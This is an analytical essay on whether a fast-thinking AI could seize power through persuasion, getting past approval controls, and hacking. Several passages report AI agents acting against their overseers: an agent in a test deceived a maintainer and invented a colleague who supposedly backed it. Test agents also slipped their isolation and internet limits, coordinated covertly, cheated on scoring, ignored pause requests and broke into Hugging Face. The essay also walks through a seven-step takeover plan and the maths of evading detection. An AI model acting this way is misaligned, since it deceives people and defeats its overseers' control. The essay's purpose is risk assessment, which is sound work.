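The episode took place between 25 and 28 July, and AISI stopped the runs within an hour of its first alert. It found no resulting harm, but it warns that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, and by alert people rather than any technical barrier. It also warns against reading too much into the behaviour. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the exercise seem impossible by legitimate means, and AISI can't yet say how far the agent understood that the people were real.

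The agent nearly persuaded Demir, but it could not change what the code did when he ran it. A skilled liar is at a disadvantage whenever the listener can easily check the claim. Outside warnings also help people who don't check for themselves. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 120 people, found that an AI with a hidden goal achieved that goal in 65.4% of decisions. When a second AI followed the conversation and privately warned the person, the rate fell to 30.4%.

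An earlier campaign against a maintainer also used invented supporters, but it took much longer. It targeted XZ Utils, a file-compression program that many Linux systems include. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates the first contribution by Jia Tan, whose real identity is unknown, to 29 October 2021. That contribution was harmless. Between April and June 2022, other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and urged the maintainer, Lasse Collin, to hand over control. Collin answered that the program was an unpaid hobby and that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do. By 30 December 2022, after 14 months of apparently useful work, Jia Tan could change the program directly. Jia Tan added the harmful code on 23 February 2024, nearly 28 months after the first contribution.

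It lasted 34 days before Andres Freund, a software developer, reported it. In a message that TechTarget quotes, Freund wrote that few Linux systems had adopted the affected versions by then, and mostly in test releases. The attacker was also unlucky. On 5 March, developers of another Linux component accepted a change that would apparently have made the attack useless on new systems. This left the attacker only weeks to act, and nobody outside that project could have foreseen it when the preparations began more than two years earlier.

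Jia Tan got in after working for years, whereas the agent failed after pressing for days. The difference in time is a plausible explanation, but two cases can't establish it, since Collin was also overworked and had nobody like Demir watching. An impostor can exploit existing trust in a short conversation, as the false financial officer did, but Jia Tan had to build trust. An AI could write two years' worth of useful contributions in an afternoon, but a maintainer who received them all at once would have no record of how the contributor behaves over time. An AI that outperforms people only over short periods is therefore most dangerous where it can imitate someone who is already trusted.

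### Call-backs, delays and second approvers

Organisations often don't let one person's agreement settle the matter. Their protections belong in the estimate, each with its own chance of failing.

With a call-back, the employee ends the conversation and phones the person the caller claimed to be, using a number from the company's own records. If the employee is allowed to skip this step, the caller can try to persuade him to, for example by saying that the transaction is secret. It is safer if the bank won't release the money until a different person has made the call, because then persuading the employee is not enough.

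A waiting period gives people time to notice a mistake, but only if something happens during the wait that could reveal it. The Arup employee made transfers for a week without discovering the fraud. If somebody has a 20% chance each day of realising that a payment is false, a one-day delay lets 80% of false payments through and a seven-day delay lets 21% through. If nobody looks, both delays let every false payment through. Some decisions also can't wait. An engineer may have to disconnect a line within minutes to save the rest of the network, and a nuclear warning may leave as little time.

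Training is less reliable protection than many companies assume. *Phishing in Organizations* tested the common practice of teaching employees immediately after they fall for a simulated phishing email. This training did not make them more resistant and may have made them more susceptible, but warnings attached to suspicious emails worked well.

A second approver seems to offer the largest gain. If each of two approvers would agree to a fraudulent request with probability 0.1, and their decisions are independent, both agree 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If their decisions are correlated, the chance is

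p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where ρ (rho) is the correlation. It is 0 when one person's answer reveals nothing about the other's, and 1 when they always answer alike. With ρ = 0.5 the chance is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5%. The second approver now stops fewer than half of the requests that get past the first, when an independent one would have stopped nine tenths.

Adding more approvers may hardly help. If each approver says yes 10% of the time, one way to get a correlation of 0.5 is for them all to make the same decision half the time, because they have seen the same forged document, and to decide independently the other half. Two approvers would then both say yes 5.5% of the time, and three would all say yes 5.05% of the time. However many the company adds, the figure never falls below 5%.

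When the same persuader approaches both approvers, their mistakes are likely to be highly correlated. Both hear the same story, supported by the same false evidence and told with the same skill. The persuader learns from the first approver which doubts to expect from the second. The persuader can also cite the first approver's agreement, and most people are less careful when they hear that a colleague has already checked. In the AISI incident, the agent invented such a colleague. Jia Tan eventually became an approver and so no longer needed to deceive a second one.

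A company can make approvers' decisions less correlated by giving the approvers different information. A second engineer who looks at the instruments, or an accountant who checks whether the supplier exists, may refuse even if the caller is just as convincing the second time. Two people who read the same email are much less independent than they seem, even if they work in different offices.

### One large payment, worked through

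Suppose an AI phones an employee who can release $25 million with one colleague's approval. It imitates the finance director and asks for an urgent payment. The numbers below are invented, and each applies only if the earlier steps have succeeded.

- The employee answers and stays on the line: 0.8.
- She agrees to the payment: 0.1.
- The call-back fails to stop it, usually because she skips it: 0.3.
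- Her colleague approves: 0.55. (Taken alone, he would agree with probability 0.1, but the correlation is 0.5, so once she has agreed his probability is 0.055 / 0.1.)
- The money is out of reach before anyone can recall it: 0.5.

The product is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.66%, or about one call in 150. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Main value | Range tried | Chance of success for one call |
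|---|---|---|---|
| The employee stays on the line | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.41% to 0.83% |
| Compliance probability of each approver, taken alone | 0.1 | 0.03 to 0.3 | 0.19% to 2.3% |
| The call-back fails | 0.3 | 0.01 to 1 | 0.02% to 2.2% |
| Correlation between the approvers | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0.12% to 1.2% |
| The money is out of reach in time | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.26% to 1.2% |

The call-back changes the answer most, by a factor of 100, while making both approvers ten times as compliant raises it by a factor of about 13. This ranking depends on the range assumed for each factor, and someone who thinks a superintelligence could raise compliance from 0.001 to 0.9 would rank them differently. But the wide range for the call-back is realistic, because some companies have none and others have one that no employee can skip.

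The number of companies matters nearly as much if the AI could target any of them. With the main values, a hundred independent calls have a 48% chance of at least one success. If the call-back fails only once in a hundred times, that chance falls to about 2%.

Now suppose the AI is so persuasive that neither approver ever refuses it. If the company has the strict call-back, one call succeeds with probability 0.8 × 1 × 0.01 × 1 × 0.5, or 0.4%. That is less than the 0.66% for the far weaker persuader at a company where employees can skip the check. The comparison holds only while the AI can't reach the person who answers the call-back. If it could also deceive that person half the time, its chance of success would rise to 20%.

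## Judging the risk when many people must be persuaded

Nobody asks a second person to approve how someone votes, so call-backs and second approvers do nothing to protect an election. Elections are protected instead by the fact that one vote almost never changes the result, so an AI that wants a particular government has to win over thousands or millions of people. The average persuasive effect is therefore the right measure here, although it was of little use in the engineer's case.

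An AI can make up for the shortness of its conversations by holding many at once. Talking for 14 minutes with each of 5 million people, or 5% of a country's 100 million adults, would take about 1.2 million hours. To do this in the week before an election, 29,000 human canvassers would each have to talk for 40 hours without a pause. An AI would have to hold about 14,000 conversations at a time for 12 hours a day. That requires little more than enough computers, but finding 5 million people who are willing to talk is much harder.

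### Getting people to talk

Most experiments on persuasion pay people to take part, so they can't show how many would talk to a chatbot otherwise. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) recruited people as a campaign might. They advertised on Meta's social networks and offered a dollar for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

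Real campaigns had similar reply rates in 2026. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, an advocacy group used an AI assistant to text more than 1.1 million voters whom it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 replied, again about 0.9%, according to WPR's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). In KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), a partner at Vector Political, which specialises in AI texting, said that the firm's 2.5 million messages had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1%. He also said that some people talk to the firm's AI for hours, but that only 10–20% of those who reply exchange ten or more texts. These rates probably agree so closely partly by luck, but 1% is a reasonable first guess at the reply rate for uninvited approaches by strangers.

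The rate could easily fall as more campaigns try this. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* reports that many voters have begun to ignore campaign texts and that Apple has added features that can filter them out of the main inbox.

Access and attention are much smaller obstacles when voters start the conversation themselves. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). But only 8% of American adults said in an October Pew Research Center survey that they had used chatbots for information about the 2026 elections, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* (2026).

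The same article describes a Yale study of about 2,500 people who use chatbots at least weekly and live in states with a Senate race. About 36% of them asked for help choosing a candidate. After users shared their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. The researchers did not measure whether the recommendations were accurate or biased.

The companies that run popular chatbots therefore have a far larger willing audience than any campaign, and so would anyone who could secretly change what those chatbots write. But a chatbot that favoured one party would also do so when journalists and researchers tested it, so the bias would have to be slight or very well hidden.

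Outsiders can already influence chatbots' answers openly. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a transport board near Denver who found that chatbots did not recognise the office he was running for. He arranged Ballotpedia profiles for himself and his opponents so that the election website would list the race. Groups on the American left and right now study how chatbots describe candidates and which sources they use, according to The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026).

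### Reach, repetition and timing

The effect on a whole population is

average shift = share of people reached × persuasive effect

In the opinion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's persuasive effect was 12.9 percentage points right after the conversation and 1.9 points months later. If 5% of a population has such a conversation, the population's average attitude shifts by about 0.65 points at first (0.05 × 12.9) and about 0.1 points months later (0.05 × 1.9).

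The next table varies how many people the AI reaches and how often it talks to each. Nobody has established what a second or third conversation adds. The table assumes that each adds half as much as the one before, and that the total fades at the same rate.

| People reached | Conversations with each | Average shift at once (pp) | Average shift months later (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
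| 5% | 1 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 3 | 1.13 | 0.17 |
| 15% | 1 | 1.94 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 1 | 6.45 | 0.95 |

Talking once to 15% of people takes as many conversations as talking three times to 5%, but it shifts average opinion 1.7 times as far. If the later conversations were as effective as the first, the two approaches would have the same effect. Talking repeatedly to fewer people would work better only if each conversation made the next more effective. Chen and colleagues think this could happen as users come to trust a chatbot and feel attached to it.

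Reach also matters more than persuasiveness, because it can vary much more. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, points out that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content. The most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times more persuasive than average ones. The rating scale also limits how far each person can move. Suppose people start at 40 on average and a superintelligence moves everyone it talks to to the maximum of 100. If it reaches 1% of the population, the population average rises by 0.6 pp, slightly less than today's AI would achieve by reaching 5%.

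Timing also matters, since a conversation on the eve of the vote has nearly seven times the effect of one held several months before. Human campaigns have to start early because they can't talk to millions of people in the last few days, but an AI could. It would then need to predict only what will still persuade people the next day, and opponents would have almost no time to respond. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher quoted in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*, makes a similar point about falsehoods that spread just before voting, especially those about how to vote.

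Rivals with the same tools would cancel most of the gain. If one side's AI reaches 5% of people and the other side's equally persuasive AI reaches 4%, the net shift is only about 0.13 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies supplying the AI might then hold the real power, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. If only one side had a superintelligence, its rivals could make up for their weaker AI by reaching more people. For example, if the superintelligence were twice as persuasive as today's AI and reached 5% of people, a rival using today's AI could match it by reaching 10%.

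### From attitude points to votes

A shift of 0.65 percentage points in average attitude does not mean that 0.65% of voters have changed sides, since many people move along the scale without crossing its middle. Even someone who crosses it may vote for a party she disagrees with on this policy, because she cares more about something else. Researchers can only find out how many votes an attitude shift changes by asking people how they will vote or, better, by finding out how they voted.

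Each voter who switches sides changes the gap between two candidates by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it. If 0.2% of voters switch, the gap changes by 0.4 percentage points. Persuading someone to stay at home changes the gap by only one vote.

A tiny shift can decide a very close contest. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the American presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million. If 269 of his voters had switched to Al Gore, Gore would have won the state. An AI that persuaded one in every 25 Bush voters it talked to would have needed about 6,700 conversations to switch that many.

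But nobody knew beforehand that Florida would be so close. An AI that could not forecast the result much better than the polls would have had to campaign in every state where the race looked close, and most of its conversations would have made no difference to the outcome. It would also have needed enough conversations to overcome the largest margin it might plausibly face. In an election that one side wins by five points, an AI that changes one vote in every 25 conversations would have to talk with more than 60% of voters to reverse the result.

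### What happens in elections

The best-known experiments on chatbots and candidates appeared in the journal *Nature* in December 2025. In the American experiment, more than 2,000 people talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect", but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

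Myers and Rosenbluth (2025) report in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* that about one American in 25 shifted to supporting the chatbot's candidate, a smaller share than in the Canadian and Polish experiments. If a chatbot really switched the votes of one in 25 people it reached, reaching 5% of voters would change 0.2% of votes. Reaching 1%, which is closer to what campaigns managed in 2026, would change 0.04%.

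Field experiments suggest that even this may be too high. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 experiments in which real American campaigns visited, phoned, wrote to or advertised to voters. The best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Effects sometimes appeared when campaigns contacted voters long before the election and researchers measured the result immediately, but those effects faded. The American chatbot experiment fits that description, since it took place some months before the vote. It is therefore weak evidence about what a chatbot could do in the final week, when most voters have heard the arguments many times.

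Conversations can have lasting effects on subjects that divide people less clearly along party lines. Hackenburg and colleagues cite field experiments in which long conversations with door-to-door canvassers durably changed people's political attitudes. In one experiment, the conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people.

Getting supporters to vote may be easier than changing their minds, but the effects are still small. Campaign texts raise turnout only slightly, according to new research described in Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*. In a 2023 experiment described in Vote Forward's *Wisconsin Supreme Court 2023*, letters raised turnout by 0.6 percentage points in a group where about a third of people normally voted. A different letter, sent to a group with 69% turnout, had a measured effect of 0.1 percentage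 points, which is too small to interpret.

The campaigns of 2026 provide little evidence about how well conversational AI changes votes. The liberal candidate won the Wisconsin race easily, and nobody reported a comparison with similar voters who got no texts. If one in 25 of the 10,000 people who replied to the texts had changed their vote, about 400 votes would have changed.

In the November midterms, campaigns and their allies spent more than $187 million promoting close to 300 AI-generated advertisements, mostly on the Republican side, according to CNA. The Democrats won by a landslide, and the winners included two candidates whom such advertisements had attacked. The Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements, so the result doesn't show that they failed. It is even weaker evidence about conversations, because viewers can't argue with a video and many of these videos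 were too absurd to believe.

Foreign governments' influence operations mostly failed to find an audience. The analysis firm Graphika found that three groups of China-linked accounts drew most of their attention from within their own circles. But some operations may have gone unnoticed, and the most successful ones would be the hardest to spot.

### Whether the fear is overblown

In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect fears about AI persuasion to prove exaggerated. They think most people will still consume little political news even when AI is widespread, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve at scale. They worry more that AI will help groups with few resources produce content and monitor people, and that governments will build their own propaganda into the models they control.

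Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025. They estimated that chatbots could win votes for $48 to $74 each, compared with $100 for video advertisements, but couldn't easily win many votes. If half of all American adults had seen their Meta advertisement, about 1.1 million would have talked with the chatbot and about 57,000 of them would have changed their vote.

Even the lower price depends on an assumption that favours chatbots. Chen and colleagues assumed that advertisements keep only 1% of their laboratory effect in real life, while chatbots keep all of theirs. The median expert they consulted thought advertisements would keep 14%, which would bring the cost of advertising down to about $7 a vote.

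Other researchers take the danger more seriously. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* cites a large survey of AI researchers in which 79% were significantly or extremely concerned that AI would manipulate public opinion on a large scale. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that expert-level persuasion used to require scarce human talent, and that anyone with access to the best AI can now get an unlimited supply of it. They expect this to favour rich campaigns, companies and governments, though they say it could also help small charities and activists. They also note that hundreds of millions of people talk with chatbots every week, including about politics, and that these conversations can shift political views.

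Winning votes with AI may also be getting cheaper. Chen and colleagues found in 2026 that newer chatbots were more persuasive than a campaign video, whereas the 2025 models had only matched one. And if voters already ask chatbots for advice, nobody has to pay for advertisements to get them to talk to one.

The two groups disagree more about how many people will talk politics with AI than about what happens when they do. The sceptics are probably right about campaigns that have to approach strangers, because few strangers respond. Their argument is weaker for an assistant that people already consult on other subjects. In a survey by political consultants that The Standard cites, one voter in five planned to use AI to look into a race on the ballot, but only 1% considered it their most credible source of election information. If voters came to trust AI more, past campaigns would be a poor guide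 to what an assistant could do.

### Charismatic leaders

*Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018) estimated that Hitler's speeches generally had a negligible effect on the Nazi vote in five national elections before the dictatorship. It compared how the vote changed in places where he had spoken with how it changed elsewhere. The result matters here because Hitler is the usual example of the few leaders who seem to have won whole nations over by talking, and their success might suggest that average effects underestimate what an exceptional speaker can do.

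The exception was the second round of the 1932 German presidential election, in which Hitler's speeches had a measurable effect. The campaign was unusually short, intense and one-sided. An AI that talked to millions of people in one week, while its rivals had nothing similar, would create much the same conditions. But Hitler still lost that election by a wide margin.

This method can detect only the extra effect of a speech on the area around it. If newspapers and party members carried Hitler's message to the whole country, they would have raised his party's vote both where he spoke and where he didn't, and the comparison would not detect that effect. The method also can't show how much his speaking helped him attract organisers and donors or stay in control of his party. The study is good evidence that a single speech by Hitler changed few local votes, but weaker evidence that his oratory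 did not matter.

Vanessa Kosoy and others reply to such doubts that social manipulation has clearly changed history. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay, uses the careers of Hitler, Lenin and Napoleon to argue that if a human could take over a country by influencing other people, a superintelligence should be able to help a human ally do the same. The essay accepts that these men were lucky in their times, but argues that Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years in advance, and that people with such open ambitions are much more common among dictators than among the general public. That suggests skill and determination helped. An AI could also back many ambitious people at once and give more help to those who make progress.

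Circumstances also mattered a great deal, though. In 1928, after Hitler had been making speeches for nearly a decade, his party received 2.6% of the vote. In July 1932, with more than five million Germans unemployed, it received 37%. He was the same speaker in both years, so his skill alone can't explain the difference. By 1932 he also had a national party, newspapers and a private army. He became chancellor in January 1933, shortly after his party had lost votes, because a few conservative politicians persuaded President Hindenburg to appoint him. An AI with only fast capabilities might be good at persuading one man, but persuading Hindenburg would have achieved nothing without the years of work before it.

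Lenin likewise spent years failing before a war gave him an opportunity. According to the essay, an AI could also wait and fail for years. It could, but it would then need an organisation that lasted that long, so its advantage in a single conversation would no longer be enough. Religious movements show how slow mass persuasion can be. The essay notes that religions have found it very difficult to win converts and have grown mostly through high birth rates, conquest or adoption by a state. One reader added that cult leaders such as Charles Manson relied on drugs and power games as well as words.

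An AI might save some of that time by persuading people who already run an organisation, such as the heads of AI companies, whose products reach almost a billion people according to the essay. It would then need to persuade only a few people instead of many, but those few have colleagues, boards and rivals to check what they do.

### How developers and official bodies rate the risk

AI developers have disagreed about whether persuasion is one of the risks that could justify holding back a model. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous abilities, included persuasion, and the company rated its o1 model's persuasion risk as "medium" in 2024. Chen and colleagues criticise this rating because it relied mainly on people's impressions of how persuasive the model's messages were. Such impressions rarely match how much a message changes people's minds.

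In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories tracked in its safety framework. The revised framework covers only severe harm, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit these criteria. The company said it would address the risk by restricting the use of its models for political campaigning and lobbying, setting rules for how they behave, and investigating misuse.

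Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold for this risk if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough that one could reasonably expect severe additional harm. The EU's Code of Practice also requires developers to assess the risk of harmful manipulation.

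Other assessments also treat persuasion as a risk. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) measures it by having models argue with people and with other models. In one test, a model tries to change a voter's opinion over several rounds. Hackenburg and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which the British government published, as one of the warnings that AI able to out-persuade experts could be highly disruptive. That report draws on mixed evidence, including findings that language models beat paid human persuaders and that larger models brought diminishing returns in persuasiveness.

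OpenAI's criteria fit the call to the voter better than the call to the engineer. A campaign that changes a fraction of a percent of votes rarely does immediate harm, and voters can usually remove a bad government at the next election. But one conversation with the right person could cause immediate and permanent harm, and OpenAI stopped tracking that ability too when it dropped its whole persuasion category. Google DeepMind's threshold covers both cases because it applies to high-stakes situations, however many people the model is talking to.

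## Hacking at speed, and long plans made of short steps

An AI may be able to break into a computer without persuading anyone. A hacking attempt can succeed or fail within seconds, and Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at hacking. They doubt that this would let an AI take control of the world, because they think that a takeover requires long plans and that intelligence helps little with such plans.

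### A plan that starts with what the AI does best

One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay replied that a superintelligence with no advantage at complicated long plans would choose simple plans that rely on its strengths. An AI running a company, for example, could ignore clever business strategy, invent a way to stop people ageing and buy the world with the proceeds. The reader didn't believe a superintelligence's planning would be limited in this way, but accepted the limit for the sake of argument.

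The reader's plan for a takeover has seven steps. The AI breaks into computer networks, then installs hidden copies of itself on as many computers as possible. It designs nanotechnology (molecular-scale machines) and trains itself to be better than average at manipulating people. It finds people who are skilled and gullible enough to build the machines, makes enough of them to survive without human infrastructure, and kills everybody. The reader puts the point of no return right after the second step.

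| Link | What could take minutes or hours | What could take much longer |
|---|---|---|
| Break into networks | Finding a flaw and getting in | Getting into well-defended networks |
| Spread hidden copies | Copying the program | Staying hidden during the rest of the plan |
| Design nanotechnology | Thinking and calculating | Testing whether the design works |
| Learn to manipulate people | Each practice conversation | Finding out what works when the stakes are high |
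| Find builders | Persuading each one | Keeping them persuaded while they build |
| Replace human infrastructure | Giving instructions | Building it |
| Kill everybody | Perhaps the attack itself | Preparing it |

The plan slows down at the second link. Copying a program to many machines might take hours, but the copies have to stay hidden for as long as the later links take. From the third link on, the AI also depends on laboratories, materials and builders, and it can't speed them up to match its own thinking. Nobody knows whether anyone could build this kind of nanotechnology.

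The plan therefore depends heavily on whether the second link is a point of no return. If nobody can remove the copies, the AI no longer needs to be fast, because it can fail at the later links for years and keep trying. But if the owners of the computers can find and delete the copies, the AI has gained only some days of computing. Large models need powerful specialised chips to run well, so most computers would be poor hiding places.

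### How retries change the odds

Suppose a plan has ten steps and each works 90% of the time. The chance that all ten work at the first attempt is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If the AI can try each step a second time, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. The chance of completing all ten steps then rises to 0.99^10, or about 90%. In general it is

(1 − (1 − p)^r)^n

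where p is the chance that one attempt at a step works, r is the number of attempts allowed at each step, and n is the number of steps. This assumes that the attempts are independent.

Retrying the whole plan once, rather than each failed step, raises the chance of success only from 35% to 58%. Most of the gain from retrying steps comes from noticing each failure and correcting it before going on. A system that can do this needs much less foresight, like the pinball player who corrects the ball after every bounce. Hacking suits this approach because an attacker can usually tell at once whether an attempt worked, and can try again with little effort.

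An attacker can no longer retry when somebody detects it, when a mistake does damage it can't repair, or when the opponent adapts. The table uses invented numbers to show how each obstacle affects the ten-step plan.

| Conditions | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|---|
| No retries | 90% | 35% |
| One retry for each step | 99% | 90% |
| One retry, but half of all failures alert someone who ends the attack | 94.5% | 57% |
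| One retry, but half of all failures destroy something the plan needs | 94.5% | 57% |
| One retry, but the opponent adapts, so the second attempt works only 30% of the time | 93% | 48% |
| One retry, but each completed step has a 5% chance of giving the attacker away | 94% | 54% |

Detection hurts long plans most. With a hundred steps and one retry for each, an undetected attacker would succeed 37% of the time. If each completed step had a 5% chance of exposing the attacker, that would fall to 0.2%. A system that is excellent at short steps could therefore complete many of them unwatched, but still fail at a long operation against people who are watching for it.

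### A 32-step attack without defenders

AISI has tested how well AI models complete a long series of steps when nobody resists. Its exercise, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 computers in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, according to AISI, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second exercise, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

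If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a system would have to succeed at each step 98.4% of the time to finish 60% of the time. With a 90% success rate at each step and no retries, it would finish only about 3% of the time. Being able to retry without penalty probably explains much of the difference. AISI let the models process up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt, and thinks they would have done better with more. The 60% figure is very rough, because six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

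AISI's practice networks are small and undefended, and the models start with access to them. The results are good evidence that AI can carry out a long series of technical steps by itself, but weak evidence that it could do so against a company that actively defends its network. AISI plans to add active defences to its exercises.

Less capable models can sometimes complete the attack too. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found that Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed significantly below the leading models. It still completed the attack in one of 10 attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Moonshot later published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves,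 so others can run it on their own computers. No company can switch off every copy of such a model, even if the model never tries to spread.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were meant to work separately and without internet access, but found ways around both restrictions. They shared what they learned on an improvised message board, then attacked other companies' systems to look for help with the test.

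| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security investigation |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the affected service, which erases the message board, but agents start a new one |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and extend their access |
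| 16 July | Hugging Face makes the break-in public |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it begins stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, notifies Hugging Face and makes its role public |

About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. These counts come from Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which summarises an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

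The message board let agents combine many short efforts into a longer one. Agents could continue where others had left off, and one passed its work to another that had the same task and a larger budget. In the 2022 discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay, a reader had argued that AI systems seemed safely limited to single tasks, partly because they kept no memory from one task to the next. The agents of 2026 worked around the lack of memory by leaving notes for one another.

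They also had plenty of retries. OpenAI erased their message board when it rebuilt the affected service, but once the tests resumed, agents stuck on their tasks built a new one. Detecting this kind of activity prevents further attempts only if someone learns of it, understands what it means and acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. One of its teams had noticed some of the activity in late May, but the people who handled the July outage didn't know how much the agents were communicating. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came 68 days after the first note.

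But the agents were bad at judging whether the whole effort made sense. Many had already found the answer they needed by cheating, some days earlier. They kept going because they wrongly believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. According to OpenAI, the attack did not improve their scores. The agents also interfered with one another, and some ignored requests to pause work that was blocking others.

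The damage seems to have been limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data. OpenAI (2026) announced its role five days later, and brought in outside security advisers to check its understanding of what the agents had done. It also stopped the tests, quarantined the research model's weights and delayed some training.

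The agents completed the first step of the reader's plan when they broke in. They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, but this isn't the same as installing copies of themselves there. OpenAI could still stop the tests and isolate the model. An AI trying to survive might have concentrated on copying its weights to other computers, but the agents' most common stated reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring program worked. The incident is strong evidence that AI can break into a defended company without being told to, and much weaker evidence that it could stay there for years.

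### When defenders have the same tools

Barak and Edelman answer fears about hacking by pointing out that defenders will have AI too, and can use it to find and repair the same flaws that attackers look for. They also hope AI will make it practical to prove mathematically that important software is free of certain kinds of flaws. Even without such proofs, Barak expects attackers and defenders to keep racing to find flaws first, much as they do today.

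Christiano partly agrees. He thinks computer security is unusual in that defenders might eventually win even against a far more capable attacker, though he said in 2022 that this wasn't yet true. He worries more about an AI attacking other things, which may be harder to protect. Vanessa Kosoy points out that a proof about software holds only if its assumptions are true. If the proof assumes that the chips work perfectly, an attacker may still get in through a flaw in them. It's also hard to specify what a defensive AI should prevent, and she asks how anyone would prove that a laboratory's protection against dangerous germs is foolproof.

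Hugging Face's experience gives Barak and Edelman some support. The company detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. But the most capable commercial models at first refused to help because their safety rules blocked work on malicious software, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The company then used GLM, a model with published weights. The attacking agents had reduced safeguards, so for a while the defenders had weaker tools than the attackers. AI companies could fix this by giving trusted defenders fuller access before an attack.

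Defenders also have to use their tools in time. Within a day of breaking in, the agents had extended their access across several parts of Hugging Face's systems. If a person has to approve every response, an attacker can take many steps while that person sleeps. OpenAI concludes that safeguards must work as fast as the agents. This means letting defensive AI cut off access without waiting for approval, and accepting that it will sometimes cut off the wrong user.

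### Whether AI is still good only at short tasks

METR estimates the length of the tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, which is different from the horizon of an action. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the figure at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so they don't show how far past that the newest models have got.

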